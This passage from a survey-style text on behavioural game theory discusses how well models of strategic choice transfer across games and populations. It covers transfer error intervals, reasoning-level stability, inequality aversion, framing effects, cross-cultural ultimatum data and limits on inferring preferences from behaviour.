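Completeness also depends on the mix of games. Suppose a model is 93 per cent complete in simple games and 20 per cent complete in complicated ones, and the two benchmarks are the same in both kinds of game. Its overall completeness is 86 per cent if there are nine simple games for every complicated one, but 57 per cent if there are equal numbers of each, even though the model and the people are the same.

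The formula also scores a theory at its best-fitting parameters, which someone predicting behaviour in a new game does not know. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) calls this score "fitted completeness" and proposes a probabilistic version that accounts for all the parameter values the theory allows. A theory scores lower on this version if many of those values predict badly.

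### Restrictiveness

A model can be highly complete because it describes people well or because it could have fitted almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) distinguish these cases in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* by measuring the model's restrictiveness. The analyst specifies a set of conceivable patterns of behaviour, draws artificial data sets from it, and checks how closely the model can approximate them, as summarised in *Theory as data compression* (2026). A model that approximates most of them badly is restrictive.

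Suppose two models are both 80 per cent complete on real data, but when fitted to artificial data, the first removes 75 per cent of the guessing error and the second removes 10 per cent. The first model does barely better on real behaviour than on artificial behaviour, whereas the second fits real behaviour well even though it cannot fit most other patterns. Quantal response equilibrium with no assumption about errors is an extreme case of the first kind, since Haile and colleagues proved that it can fit any behaviour in a single game.

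An older measure, which Selten proposed in 1991, is the share of possible data sets that a model fits perfectly. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* objects that this measure gives the same score to two models that each allow half of all patterns, even if one expresses a clear regularity and the other allows an arbitrary half. The newer measure works by simulation, so an analyst can apply it to a model whose implications she can't derive on paper. But she has to choose which artificial patterns count as conceivable, and the score depends on that choice.

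Counting a model's parameters is a poor way to measure how restrictive it is. A common version of prospect theory has four parameters, yet Fudenberg, Gao and Liang found that it rules out very few ways of valuing simple lotteries. When a restrictive model fits well, the fit is not automatic, but the model may still not transfer, because the regularity behind the fit could be peculiar to one laboratory.

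### Transfer error and its forecast intervals

Andrews and colleagues measure transfer directly. A researcher fits a model on one or more domains, their word for settings, and uses it in another. The raw transfer error is its average error there. Since some domains are harder to predict than others, they also divide this error by one of two benchmarks, for which Wu (2026), in *Computational Methods in Economics*, a dissertation with a newer version of the work, uses these names:

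- *Transfer deterioration* divides by the error the same model would have if the researcher refitted it on the new domain.
- *Transfer shortfall* divides by the lowest error that any model in a chosen set would have after refitting there.

If the imported model has an error of $6, refitting would reduce it to $5, and the best competitor would reach $4, the deterioration is 6/5 = 1.2 and the shortfall is 6/4 = 1.5. A low deterioration doesn't by itself show that a model predicts well. Random guessing has a deterioration of exactly 1, because refitting can't improve it.

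One successful transfer might be luck, so Andrews and colleagues ask how large the error is likely to be when both the training domain and the new domain are chosen at random. Suppose an analyst has data from 44 domains. She fits the model on one domain and records its error on each of the other 43, then repeats this with each domain as the training domain, which gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 transfer errors. She drops the lowest and highest 5 per cent of these errors and uses the range of the rest as her forecast interval for the error in a 45th domain.

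The method assumes that every domain, including the new one, is an independent draw from one population. Only chance then determined which of the 45 she has not seen. A full table for 45 domains would hold 45 × 44 = 1,980 errors, of which she has 1,892, or 96 per cent. Her interval contains 90 per cent of those, and 90 per cent of 96 per cent is 86 per cent. The proof has to allow for the fact that the interval itself depends on which domain is missing, but it arrives at the same number. With n domains, r of them used for training, and τ the upper percentile she keeps (0.95 here),

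coverage ≥ (2τ − 1) × (n − r) / (n + 1)

The assumption allows the domains to be dissimilar and the model to be wrong, but it rules out differences between domains that someone could have predicted, such as a trend over time.

The number of domains limits the guarantee, however much data each contains. With five domains and one used for training, the formula can't guarantee more than 67 per cent, even if the analyst keeps every error. This is a serious constraint for games, where a researcher might have 100,000 choices but only five families of games. The interval also applies to the procedure of fitting on one random domain and predicting another, not to any particular fitted model.

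### Lotteries in 44 subject pools

Andrews and colleagues tried the method on certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people consider as good as a given lottery. They collected data on 44 subject pools from 14 papers, with between 72 and 8,906 observations per pool, and compared four main approaches. Expected utility has one parameter and weights the value of each prize by its probability. Prospect theory has up to four parameters and also allows for people distorting probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. A random forest averages many decision trees that each sort lotteries by a series of yes-or-no questions. Kernel regression bases its predictions on the most similar lotteries in the data.

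Within a single pool, the two machine-learning methods did slightly better than the two economic models. Both methods had lower errors than either economic model in 38 of the 44 pools. On average, the error was 1.06 times the random forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility.

Across pools the order changed. Wu reports these 86 per cent forecast intervals for a model trained on one pool and used on another:

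| | Raw error, dollars | Shortfall | Deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory, four parameters | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The machine-learning methods are less reliable than prospect theory, but not consistently worse. They can transfer well, since the lower ends of the ranges are almost the same, but their upper ends are about twice as high in dollars. The random forest beat prospect theory in about 35 per cent of the pairs, though rarely by much, and in the worst pair its error was nearly 33 times as large.

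Even the economic models' errors have a long tail. If the analyst keeps all 1,892 errors instead of the middle 90 per cent, coverage rises to 96 per cent and the upper end of the interval for expected utility rises from $16 to nearly $23,000.

Thirty of the 44 pools come from a single study of different countries, so it is hard to treat them as independent draws. Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the 14 papers as one domain. The machine-learning methods again transferred less well, although coverage fell to 78 per cent. Training on three pools instead of one narrowed the gap.

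New people alone did not cause the difference between the economic models and the flexible algorithms. Andrews and colleagues tested whether the algorithms were picking up quirks of one group of people by using only the 30 country samples, in which people had valued almost exactly the same lotteries. The two kinds of model then had indistinguishable intervals for raw error. When the researchers rearranged the same data so that each domain was one lottery, valued by people from every country, the economic models transferred much better.

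Suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree trained only on this lottery predicts $3 for every lottery, even one that pays $20 with probability one tenth and $10 otherwise, where the smallest prize is $10. Expected utility fitted to the same valuation predicts just under $11 for that second lottery, because it has a formula connecting one lottery to another. Real data show a similar pattern. Andrews and colleagues fitted a simple rule that puts the random forest's error at 5.5 times that of prospect theory when the training pool contains only one pair of prizes, and at 1.4 times otherwise.

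This supports using a structured model when the new case has different payoffs, but only for lotteries. Nobody in these experiments had to guess what another person would do, and a formula for beliefs might transfer much less well than one for risk.

### When the new game comes from another population

A researcher with 44 dictator experiments could obtain an 86 per cent interval for the error in a 45th. She could not use that interval for the common fund, because a sample of dictator experiments never includes a public-goods game. The experiments a researcher has often differ in less obvious ways from those she wants to predict. Experimenters choose games they expect to be interesting, and they choose sites for practical reasons. Andrews and colleagues cite Allcott's finding that the places where the company Opower ran energy-saving experiments differed from other places in ways related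 to how well the programme worked.

If the analyst knows how much more common each kind of domain is in the new population, she can weight the observed errors accordingly. If she knows only a limit, she can compute the worst case. Let Γ be the largest factor by which any data set could be more likely, or less likely, in the new population than in the old. The guarantee becomes

coverage ≥ (2τ − 1) × (n − r) / (n + Γ²)

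With 44 domains, it falls from 86 per cent to 81 at Γ = 2, 56 at Γ = 5 and 27 at Γ = 10. The interval also gets wider, because the analyst has to use the least favourable weights.

Without a limit on Γ, the analyst gets no useful guarantee, but she can still compare models. Andrews and colleagues found that prospect theory's worst-case upper bound was below the random forest's at every Γ, for every percentile from the median up. Its advantage is therefore fairly robust to a different mix of domains. But the calculation only reweights errors she has already observed. If the new game has a feature that none of the old domains had, such as a machine as the partner, she has no errors from games with that feature to reweight.

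Testing a model on families of games it was not fitted to is more useful for rejecting models than for approving them. An analyst who needs predictions for a new family can leave out each family she has in turn, fit the model to the rest, and check its predictions for the one left out. If the model fails, she has no reason to trust it on the new family. If it passes, her confidence still depends on an argument that the new family differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other.

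### Language models that may have read the experiment

Holding out data works only if the model has never had access to it. Analysts usually can't be sure of this with a language model, because it learns from an enormous amount of text that may include the paper reporting the held-out experiment. For example, it could predict the 11–20 game almost perfectly by reproducing the published result, in which 32 per cent of Arad and Rubinstein's subjects asked for 17. Removing the game from the analyst's own training data wouldn't prevent this.

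Wu treats the validity of simulated participants as a transfer problem, in which the model's success on known experiments has to carry over to the setting of interest. If the model has memorised those experiments, its success on them is not evidence of an ability that could carry over.

One check is to change a rule so that the published result becomes a bad prediction. If the bonus in the 11–20 game is 2 shekels instead of 20, asking for 17 pays at most 19. Few people should do that, because they can get 20 for certain by asking for 20. A language model that still predicts a third of people will ask for 17 is probably repeating the published result. A sensible prediction is weaker evidence that the model transfers, since it may come from adjusting a memorised result for the new bonus.

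The safer test is a new experiment in which the analyst fixes the model and the prompt and records the model's predictions before collecting the human choices. If she has to use existing data, she should compare the end date of the model's training data with the date the results first circulated, which can be years before publication. *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, for example, was available as a draft in November 2017 and appeared in a journal in 2019. Even results newer than the model's training data are unsafe if the model can search the web during the test.

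## What happens when the parameters are carried to another game

A researcher can estimate parameters in one game, such as how many steps people reason or how much guilt they feel about being ahead, and use them to predict behaviour in another. She can use the population's parameters to predict the distribution of choices, or each person's own parameters to predict what that person will do. Experimenters have tried both and found populations considerably easier to predict than individuals.

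### One set of parameters for ten data sets

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared five behavioural models on 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games from ten earlier studies. They held out whole games, but the training and test sets both included games from every study, so this tested the models on new games of familiar kinds.

Quantal level-k predicted the pooled data best, giving the observed choices a probability nearly 10¹⁰⁹ times as high as random guessing did. The figure for the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model was about 10⁹⁰. That model limits players' steps of reasoning but leaves out errors that become less likely the more they reduce a player's payoff. Quantal response equilibrium, which includes these errors but doesn't limit the steps, predicted better than the cognitive hierarchy model on some data sets and worse on others. On four of the ten separate data sets, some other model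 predicted significantly better than quantal level-k.

The winning model's parameters are harder to believe than its predictions. They put 32 per cent of people at level 0, although researchers who use such models usually assume that almost nobody is at that level. They also imply that level-2 players badly underestimate how reliably level-1 players choose the better action. If one action is worth 10 cents more than another, a level-1 player with the fitted precision of 0.16 chooses it 83 per cent of the time. Level-2 players respond as if that precision were 0.05 and the rate only 62 per cent.

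Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that people may really misjudge each other like this, or that the odd value makes up for something the model leaves out. A level-2 player in this model thinks only about level 1. If she also took account of level 0, she would know that 43 per cent of the people below her choose at random, and she would expect the better action 69 per cent of the time. Underestimating level-1 players affects her choices in much the same way as taking account of level 0 would. When they tried 29 versions of the model, one with only two parameters predicted better than the original with five. Its parameters are the average number of steps and a single precision for everyone, and its players know the true mix of levels below their own.

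The average number of steps also changes a great deal with the data. Camerer, Ho and Chong recommended 1.5 for the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model, as a reasonable guess for games in general. Wright and Leyton-Brown's detailed analysis of the pooled data puts it between 0.70 and 0.76 with 99 per cent probability. (Their introduction gives 0.51 to 0.59, which conflicts with the later sections but is even further from 1.5.) Lowering the average from 1.5 to 0.73 raises the model's estimate of the share of people who choose at random from 22 to 48 per cent. Some of that increase may reflect ordinary errors by people who do think ahead, because this model has no other way to represent mistakes.

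The narrow interval describes an average over these 142 games, so a researcher shouldn't use it to forecast the estimate for the next game. The median estimate was below 1 in eight of the ten data sets but 1.43 in another. It was 0.22 in the four games with more than five actions per player, and Arad and Rubinstein's estimate for the 11–20 game was 2.36. The corresponding share of people at level 0 ranges from 80 per cent for an estimate of 0.22 to 9 per cent for 2.36.

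A single value may still be good enough for some purposes. *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) reports that Camerer, Ho and Chong found that holding the average constant across many games reduced the likelihood relatively little. This is evidence that the population is fairly stable, but it doesn't show whether the people who think two steps ahead in one game also do so in another.

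### Does a person keep her reasoning level?

Georganas, Healy and Weber tested this with 116 students at Ohio State University, who played ten games without feedback. Four were undercutting games. In the simplest, two players each choose a number from 1 to 7. If one player chooses 4 or below, the other wins $10 from them by choosing exactly one less. If one player chooses a higher number, the other wins by choosing 4. A level-1 player chooses 4, a level-2 player chooses 3, and a level-3 player chooses 2.

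The other six were guessing games, in which a player earns more the closer her guess is to a given multiple of the other player's guess. For example, one player guesses between 100 and 500 and aims for 0.7 times the other's guess, while the other guesses between 300 and 900 and aims for 1.3 times hers. If the first player is level-1, she expects the other to guess 600, the middle of his range, so she guesses 420. If she is level-2, she expects him to do the same calculation and guess 390, so she guesses 273.

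Georganas and colleagues estimated each student's level and checked how often it was the same in two games. Some matches would occur even if everyone drew a new level at random for every game, so the table includes the match rate expected in that case.

| | Same level, per cent | Expected from random levels, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6 | 26.3 |
| Two guessing games | 34.7 | 31.1 |
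| Undercutting games and guessing games | 27.3 | 29.4 |

Students' levels persisted fairly well from one undercutting game to another, but hardly at all between guessing games. A student's level in one family of games did not help predict their level in the other. When two students were compared, the one with the higher level in the undercutting games was slightly more likely to have the lower level in the guessing games. An IQ test, a memory test and three other quizzes also generally failed to predict levels.

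Poor measurement could explain part of this. Only 14 per cent of the guesses matched any level's exact prediction, so most of the estimated levels depend on the assumed distribution of errors. In an earlier experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford with the same type of game, 49 per cent matched, but those subjects first had to pass a test on calculating best responses. The distribution of levels in the population wasn't stable across the guessing games either. The estimated share at level 0 was 1 per cent in one game and 43 per cent in another.

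Some older results look more favourable. In 22 matrix games studied by Chong and colleagues, people's average level in the first half explained 37 per cent of the variation in the second half. Stahl and Wilson classed 35 of 48 subjects as stable between two sets of matrix games, but their test was lenient. It counted a subject as stable if her original type had at least a 15 per cent probability based on the second set. In both studies, people also saw the games in the same format.

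In *Consistent Depth of Reasoning in Level-k Models*, Cooper, Fatas and colleagues tested for inconsistency without estimating anyone's level. They used five classes of four games each, changing only the two players' payoffs within a class. A level-1 player thinks her rival chooses without considering payoffs, so she should react when her own payoffs change but not when her rival's do. A level-2 player expects her rival to be at level 1, so she should react to changes in the rival's payoffs. In three of the classes, she should also ignore changes in her own payoffs, because they do not affect her best response.

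Only about 20 per cent of subjects clearly followed either pattern within a class, and almost nobody followed the same one in all three classes. Cooper and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that allowed for noisy choices. It classified 43 per cent of people as drawing a new level for every game, 46 per cent as drawing one for every class, and 11 per cent as having a fixed level.

The same model predicted the population well. Cooper and colleagues fitted it to four classes of games and used it to simulate the fifth. The simulated distribution of choices was close to the real one. This is possible because the prediction requires only that the mix of levels stay the same, even if individuals change levels.

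But assuming fixed levels can distort the population estimates too. When Cooper and colleagues restricted their model to one level per person, the estimated levels rose modestly and the estimated noise rose a lot, because the model then counted changes of level as mistakes.

### Opponents who are known to be rational

People may be able to think several steps ahead but stop early because they expect others to stop early. Their choices then reflect their beliefs about the other players as well as their own ability. In *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) tried to remove the differences in beliefs by telling subjects that they were playing against fully rational computer players.

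Chen and colleagues had subjects play guessing games and ring games. A ring game has four players, and each player's payoff depends on her own action and the action of the next player round the ring. One player has an action that is best whatever anyone else does, and the others can work backwards from that. To avoid assumptions about level 0, they measured reasoning by how many rounds of removing bad actions a person's choice would survive.

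Against the computer players, about 38 per cent of subjects showed the same depth of reasoning in both kinds of game, 6 percentage points more than expected by chance. Subjects' rankings by depth of reasoning were more stable, and the order of two randomly chosen subjects was more than three times as likely to stay the same as to reverse. When the opponents' choices came from earlier human subjects, the share who showed the same depth in both kinds of game was not significantly above chance, though rankings still persisted to a smaller extent.

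This is good evidence that strategic ability is partly a stable trait. But 6 points is a small gain, and most people's measured level still changed between the games. The result also has limited use for predicting play between people, because an analyst who knows how far someone can think still needs to know what she expects of her opponent.

### Envy and guilt in four games

Social preferences, such as a dislike of being ahead of or behind others, could plausibly stay stable across games even if a person's reasoning level doesn't. *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2006) tested this for inequality aversion by having the same people play four games once each, without feedback.

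Blanco, Engelmann and Normann estimated envy from the ultimatum game, where each subject said which whole-dollar offers out of $20 she would accept. For guilt they used a modified dictator game. Each subject chose 21 times between $20 for herself with nothing for the other person, and an equal outcome that ranged from $0 each to $20 each. Someone who is indifferent when the equal outcome is $8 each has a guilt parameter of 0.6, because 20 − 0.6 × 20 = 8. Neither estimate depends on what the subject expects anyone else to do. Eleven of the 72 subjects gave answers with no single switching point, and the analysis covers the other 61.

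A proposer in the ultimatum game whose guilt is above 0.5 should offer half, for the same reason as a dictator. There were 33 such people, and 29 people offered half. If the guilt estimates and the offers had come from separate experiments, an analyst would probably have counted this as a success. The table compares each person's guilt estimate with their offer, leaving out two subjects who offered more than half.

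| | Offered half | Offered less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt above 0.5 | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| Guilt below 0.5 | 11 | 15 | 26 |
| Total | 29 | 30 | 59 |

If guilt had nothing to do with offers, about 16 of the 29 equal offers would have come from the high-guilt group, because that group is larger. The actual number was 18, and a perfect relationship would have made it 29. The row totals can almost exactly match the column totals even when the individual cells are close to what chance would produce.

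The 15 high-guilt people who offered less than half contradict the model. The 11 low-guilt people who offered half are consistent with it, since they may have feared a refusal.

The public-goods game gave a similar result. Two players each had $10, and every dollar put in the pool returned 70 cents to each of them, so anyone with a guilt parameter below 0.3 should contribute nothing. Twenty people had guilt below 0.3 and 17 people contributed nothing, but only 7 people were in both groups. The other 13 low-guilt people contributed something, and 10 of them put in at least half their money.

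In the fourth game, the model underestimated how many people would defect, but it did help predict which people would. The game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player saw the first player's move before choosing. If the first player cooperated, the second could cooperate, which gave both $14, or defect, which gave her $17 and left the first player with $7. Defecting earned her $3 more, but the model subtracts 10 times her guilt parameter from her utility, so it predicts that she will defect only if that parameter is below 0.3. By this rule 20 people would defect, but 38 did. Still, 80 per cent of the people with guilt below 0.3 defected, compared with 54 per cent of the others, a statistically significant difference.

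A second player who has just seen her partner cooperate doesn't have to guess what the partner will do, so her choice is more like the dictator choices from which Blanco and colleagues estimated guilt. The first player does have to guess, and envy didn't help predict what first players did. Of the 30 who should have cooperated on the model's assumptions, 10 cooperated, as did 11 of the 31 who should have defected.

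These groups are small, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected. The data also raise doubts about the parameters themselves. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that guilt never exceeds envy and that people with more of one tend to have more of the other. In this sample, 23 of the 61 people had more guilt than envy, and the correlation between the two was −0.03. The distribution of envy, however, was close to the one Fehr and Schmidt assumed.

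### The cooperative phenotype

In the same data, people's choices were related across games, not random. Those who returned cooperation as second players in the prisoner's dilemma also tended to cooperate as first players, contribute more to the public good and make higher offers in the ultimatum game. Nine people offered half, cooperated in both roles and contributed at least half their endowment. Another eleven did the opposite in all four decisions. If the decisions had been unrelated, these two groups would have had about seven people in total instead of twenty. Envy and guilt do not explain the pattern well. In the model, low envy makes cooperation less risky, yet the eleven uncooperative people had less envy than the rest of the sample.

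Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand, in *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*, argue that some people are more cooperative than others across games. They found significant correlations between play in the dictator game, the public-goods game and the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014), in *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, also found a substantial correlation between play in the dictator game and in a prisoner's dilemma where people could choose how much to cooperate.

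Capraro, Jordan and Rand also discuss an earlier experiment that found no correlation between behaviour in a public-goods game and 21 dictator choices, the design that Blanco and colleagues used. They suspect that people making so many similar choices in a row kept each answer consistent with the last, which could have hidden a real relationship. This is a fair objection to getting a precise number from a long list of choices. But the choices can't have been pure noise, because the guilt they measured predicted who would return a partner's cooperation.

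How general the phenotype is depends partly on how different the games are. In all of them, a person can give up money so that someone else has more. Capraro, Jordan and Rand describe the public-goods game as a four-person version of their prisoner's dilemma, so a correlation between the two shows that cooperation carries over when the number of players changes. That correlation is weaker evidence about behaviour in a game like the 11–20 game, where players have nothing to give.

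A correlation is also not enough for a forecast. An analyst can use it to predict that someone who gives generously in the dictator game will probably contribute more than other people, but not how much people will contribute on average. If everyone gave half as much in the new game, the correlation would be unchanged, but predictions based on the old amounts would be too high. Even with the right average, the gain for individual forecasts may be small. At a correlation of 0.4, knowing a person's gift in one game reduces the typical error in predicting her contribution in another by about 8 per cent.

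A ranking might be enough for a machine to choose a partner from a group, but to decide whether to risk cooperating with a particular person, it needs a probability, which requires both the ranking and the average.

### The same game after practice

Parameters can also change when the game stays the same. *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) uses data on 394 students who each played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. Before each repeated game, students chose one of ten strategies to use throughout, such as always defecting, or cooperating until the partner defects. In the first and last games, they also reported which strategies they expected others to choose.

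Students' reported beliefs matter because two people can choose the same strategy for different reasons. A student may always defect because she thinks others pick strategies at random, which is a level-1 belief, or because she expects others to have worked out that they should always defect, which is a level-2 belief. Gill and Rosokha assigned a student to a level only when both her strategy and her beliefs fitted it. Students were more likely to be at level 2 and less likely to be at level 1 in the last game than in the first.

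Chong and colleagues found a similar rise without repeating any game. Average levels were higher in the second half of their 22 matrix games than in the first. A researcher who estimates levels from experienced subjects will therefore tend to overestimate how far newcomers think ahead, even if the model is right and the newcomers come from the same university.

This also affects learning models such as experience-weighted attraction. An analyst who takes these models' starting values from the end of one experiment may give beginners in the next the habits of people who have already played 25 games.

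## Finding out why a transfer failed

Suppose a model fitted to students predicts that 60 per cent of people will cooperate in a new prisoner's dilemma, but only 35 per cent do. The students may have had more practice than the new subjects, or the new subjects may have read different instructions or come from a place with different customs. The model may also have been wrong about the students. Each cause needs a different fix, so the analyst has to change one thing at a time and see which change produces the gap.

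### The name of the game

A model may fail to transfer because the game's name affects how people play, and a payoff table leaves the name out. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had people play the same prisoner's dilemma as either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the "Community Game", according to a survey of such experiments by Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*. The players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate, and the people who had predicted the players' choices greatly underestimated the name's effect.

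That estimate comes from 48 people who played seven rounds, so its size is uncertain. In the same survey, a one-round experiment with 448 people found a difference of 18.5 points and another with 204 people found 10.7. In a third, with 52 people and "Banker" as the contrasting name, cooperation was 8.9 points lower under "Community". An analyst therefore can't assume that a new name explains a gap of 25 points. She can test this by randomly assigning the two wordings to people from one population and keeping the payoffs fixed. Any difference between the two groups would then come from the wording or from chance.

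If she finds one, she still has to decide which part of the model to change. Take a player in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 whose envy and guilt are both 0.8. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 to this player and cooperating alone is worth −4. Defecting is worth 1 whatever her partner does, because guilt reduces the 5 she earns against a cooperator to 1. She therefore cooperates if she thinks the chance that her partner will cooperate is above 5/7, or 71 per cent. If a different name for the game raises her estimate of that chance from 60 to 80 per cent, she switches from defecting to cooperating, even though her preferences are the same. If she moves second and has seen her partner cooperate, she cooperates under either name.

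If names instead changed preferences, they should also matter when a player doesn't have to guess what the other will do. *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) found more cooperation in the "Community Game" than in the "Stock Market Game", but the difference disappeared when only one player controlled her action, and also when the players moved in turn. *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* (Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, 2019) found a similar contrast without using names. Some subjects could give money to the other player and others could take the other player's money, with the same possible payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was more than twice as high in the giving version, and people also expected more of it. In the dictator game, results did not differ significantly between the two versions.

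The evidence favours beliefs, though not in every case. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), contributions were higher under "Wall Street" than under "Community", and the difference disappeared after controlling for beliefs. But Goerg and colleagues cite dictator experiments by Capraro and Vanzo in which people were more generous when the instructions called the selfish option stealing or taking than when they described the choice as giving or donating. Bernold and colleagues measured the social preferences of 188 people separately and found that these preferences predicted contributions best in the "Community" version. So a game's name may also affect how far people act on preferences they already have.

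### Habits from elsewhere and learning on the spot

People may also bring different habits to the same instructions. Henrich (2000) raised this possibility after running the ultimatum game among the Machiguenga, small-scale farmers in the Peruvian Amazon. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues followed this up in *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective* (2005), running the game with 564 pairs in 15 small-scale societies. Each pair played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages.

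Average offers ranged from about 25 per cent of the money among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 per cent in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling community, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in industrialised societies. Refusals varied too. The Machiguenga refused only one offer, although more than three quarters of their offers were below 30 per cent. The Hadza of Tanzania refused 24 per cent of all offers, and the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers above half nearly as often as offers below it. Inequality aversion with guilt below 1 can't explain the refusal of an offer above half.

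Procedures varied between the sites, which could account for some of the spread, but offers still differed when the same experimenter used the same protocol in three places. They averaged 26 per cent among the Machiguenga, 34 per cent among the Mapuche of Chile and 48 per cent among students in Los Angeles.

Two features of a society accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in average offers across the fifteen societies: how much people's livelihood depends on cooperating with non-relatives, and how much they rely on markets and live in larger, more complex communities. The fitted equation gives average offers of 52 per cent for Lamalera and 34 per cent for the Machiguenga, a gap of 18 points, which is over half of the real gap of 31. The equation was fitted to societies already studied, using rankings that the field researchers drew up by comparing notes, and nobody has shown that it would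 predict offers in a sixteenth. Group membership also explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in individual offers, so knowing someone's society does little to predict what that person will offer.

Low offers in a new population could mean less generosity or less fear of refusal, and dictator gifts can show which. In two of the three societies where Henrich and colleagues ran both games, gifts were about 13 percentage points lower than ultimatum offers (31 against 44 per cent among the Orma of Kenya, and 20 against 33 per cent among the Hadza). The difference was 5 points among the Tsimane of Bolivia, who refused none of their 70 ultimatum offers. An analyst who transfers a model from the Tsimane to the Orma would therefore need to change the estimate of proposers' beliefs about refusal more than the estimate of their generosity.

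Habits from outside the laboratory should be visible in the first round. If people learn during the task, the model should predict the first round well and get worse as they gain feedback. How much learning matters depends on the game. In repeated public-goods games with the same partners, students' contributions fall towards zero, so a model fitted to the average over all rounds will underpredict what people contribute when they play once. In the ultimatum game, Henrich and colleagues report that repetition with feedback changes offers by only 1 or 2 per cent, so practice with the game is unlikely to explain the gap between the Machiguenga and the students.

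Contributions may fall because players have learned that keeping their money pays, or because they have given up on partners who contribute little. To distinguish between these explanations, the analyst can put the same players into new groups. Contributions should start low if the players have learned to keep their money, but recover if they were reacting to their old partners.

### A model with the wrong form

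A model can fail to transfer just because the payoffs have changed, even if the people and the wording are the same and there is no feedback. In that case, its parameters may reflect something about the old game that the formula leaves out, such as how difficult the game was.

In the ultimatum data, for example, Henrich and colleagues used the refusals in each society with suitable data to calculate which offer would have earned proposers the most on average. Actual offers were higher, and clearly higher in about half of these societies. One conventional explanation is risk aversion, since generous offers are safer. The researchers assumed that proposers had the utility function x^ρ, where x is the money kept and a lower ρ means more dislike of risk, and looked for the value of ρ that would make the actual offers optimal.

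The values were absurd in five of the groups. The least extreme came from the Shona of Zimbabwe, with a corresponding ρ of about 0.13. A model with this parameter could reproduce the Shona's average offer, but it would also predict that they value an even chance of $9 at 4 cents. When the researchers measured attitudes to risk directly among the Mapuche and the Sangu of Tanzania, people in both groups preferred risk on average, and their attitudes did not predict their offers.

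Pessimism about refusals fits the offers better. The Shona offered 44 per cent on average, slightly above the 40 per cent that would have been best under the most pessimistic reading of the refusal data. They may have been avoiding any offer that could be refused. A lottery with known odds has no second player who can refuse, so if this explanation is right, we can't infer anything from their offers about how they value lotteries.

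The most direct test for absorbed features is to measure the parameter in a task where no other motive can affect the choice. Refitting the model to several games from the new setting also helps. If the refitted model's error stays well above that of the best predictor with the same inputs, no parameter values would have worked and the formula is inadequate. If refitting removes most of the error, the result is harder to interpret, because the people may be different or the old parameter values may have been absorbing something.

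### Choices that fit many explanations

An analyst who rules out all these causes can still misread why people chose as they did, because a choice reflects both what a person wants and how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the two, even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

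They describe a person by a goal, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They first argue that behaviour alone can't rule out any goal, because for every goal there is some planner that would produce the observed behaviour, even if that planner just ignores the goal and outputs the behaviour directly.

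Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Since applying the planner to the goal gives back the behaviour, no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. But three absurd explanations come very close to that minimum, because each adds only a few lines to the description:

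- The person is a perfect maximiser. Her goal gives 1 point to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else, and she always picks the highest score.
- She is a perfect minimiser of the opposite goal. Whatever she does scores −1, everything else scores 0, and she always picks the lowest score.
- She has no preferences. Every action scores 0, and she follows a fixed rule that happens to prescribe what she does.

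The last step is that a sensible explanation is longer than these absurd ones, because it must also specify which of her choices are mistakes and how serious each is. A simplicity rule would then prefer the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann present this step as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. They give good reasons to think a sensible explanation would be long, but human behaviour is also complicated, and real goals combined with real limitations might be the most compact way to generate it.

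A related result does not depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the goal in any sensible explanation, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever goal it is given, the behaviour is unchanged and the explanation is hardly any longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who wants money and is fairly good at getting it from one who wants to lose money and is correspondingly bad at it.

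These explanations agree in every situation because they are built from complete knowledge of the behaviour. An analyst who has seen only one game also has to guess how each explanation extends to other games. Suppose a dictator can choose the left option, which gives $5 to each person, or the right option, which gives her $8 and the other person $2. She picks the left. The table shows what four explanations predict for her next two choices, with her own payoff first.

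| | Left 5, 5; right 8, 2 | Left 8, 2; right 5, 5 | Left 5, 5; right 2, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants equality, always chooses best | Left | Right | Left |
| Wants inequality, always chooses worst | Left | Right | Left |
| Wants nothing, always takes the left | Left | Left | Left |
| Wants money for herself, always chooses worst | Left | Right | Right |

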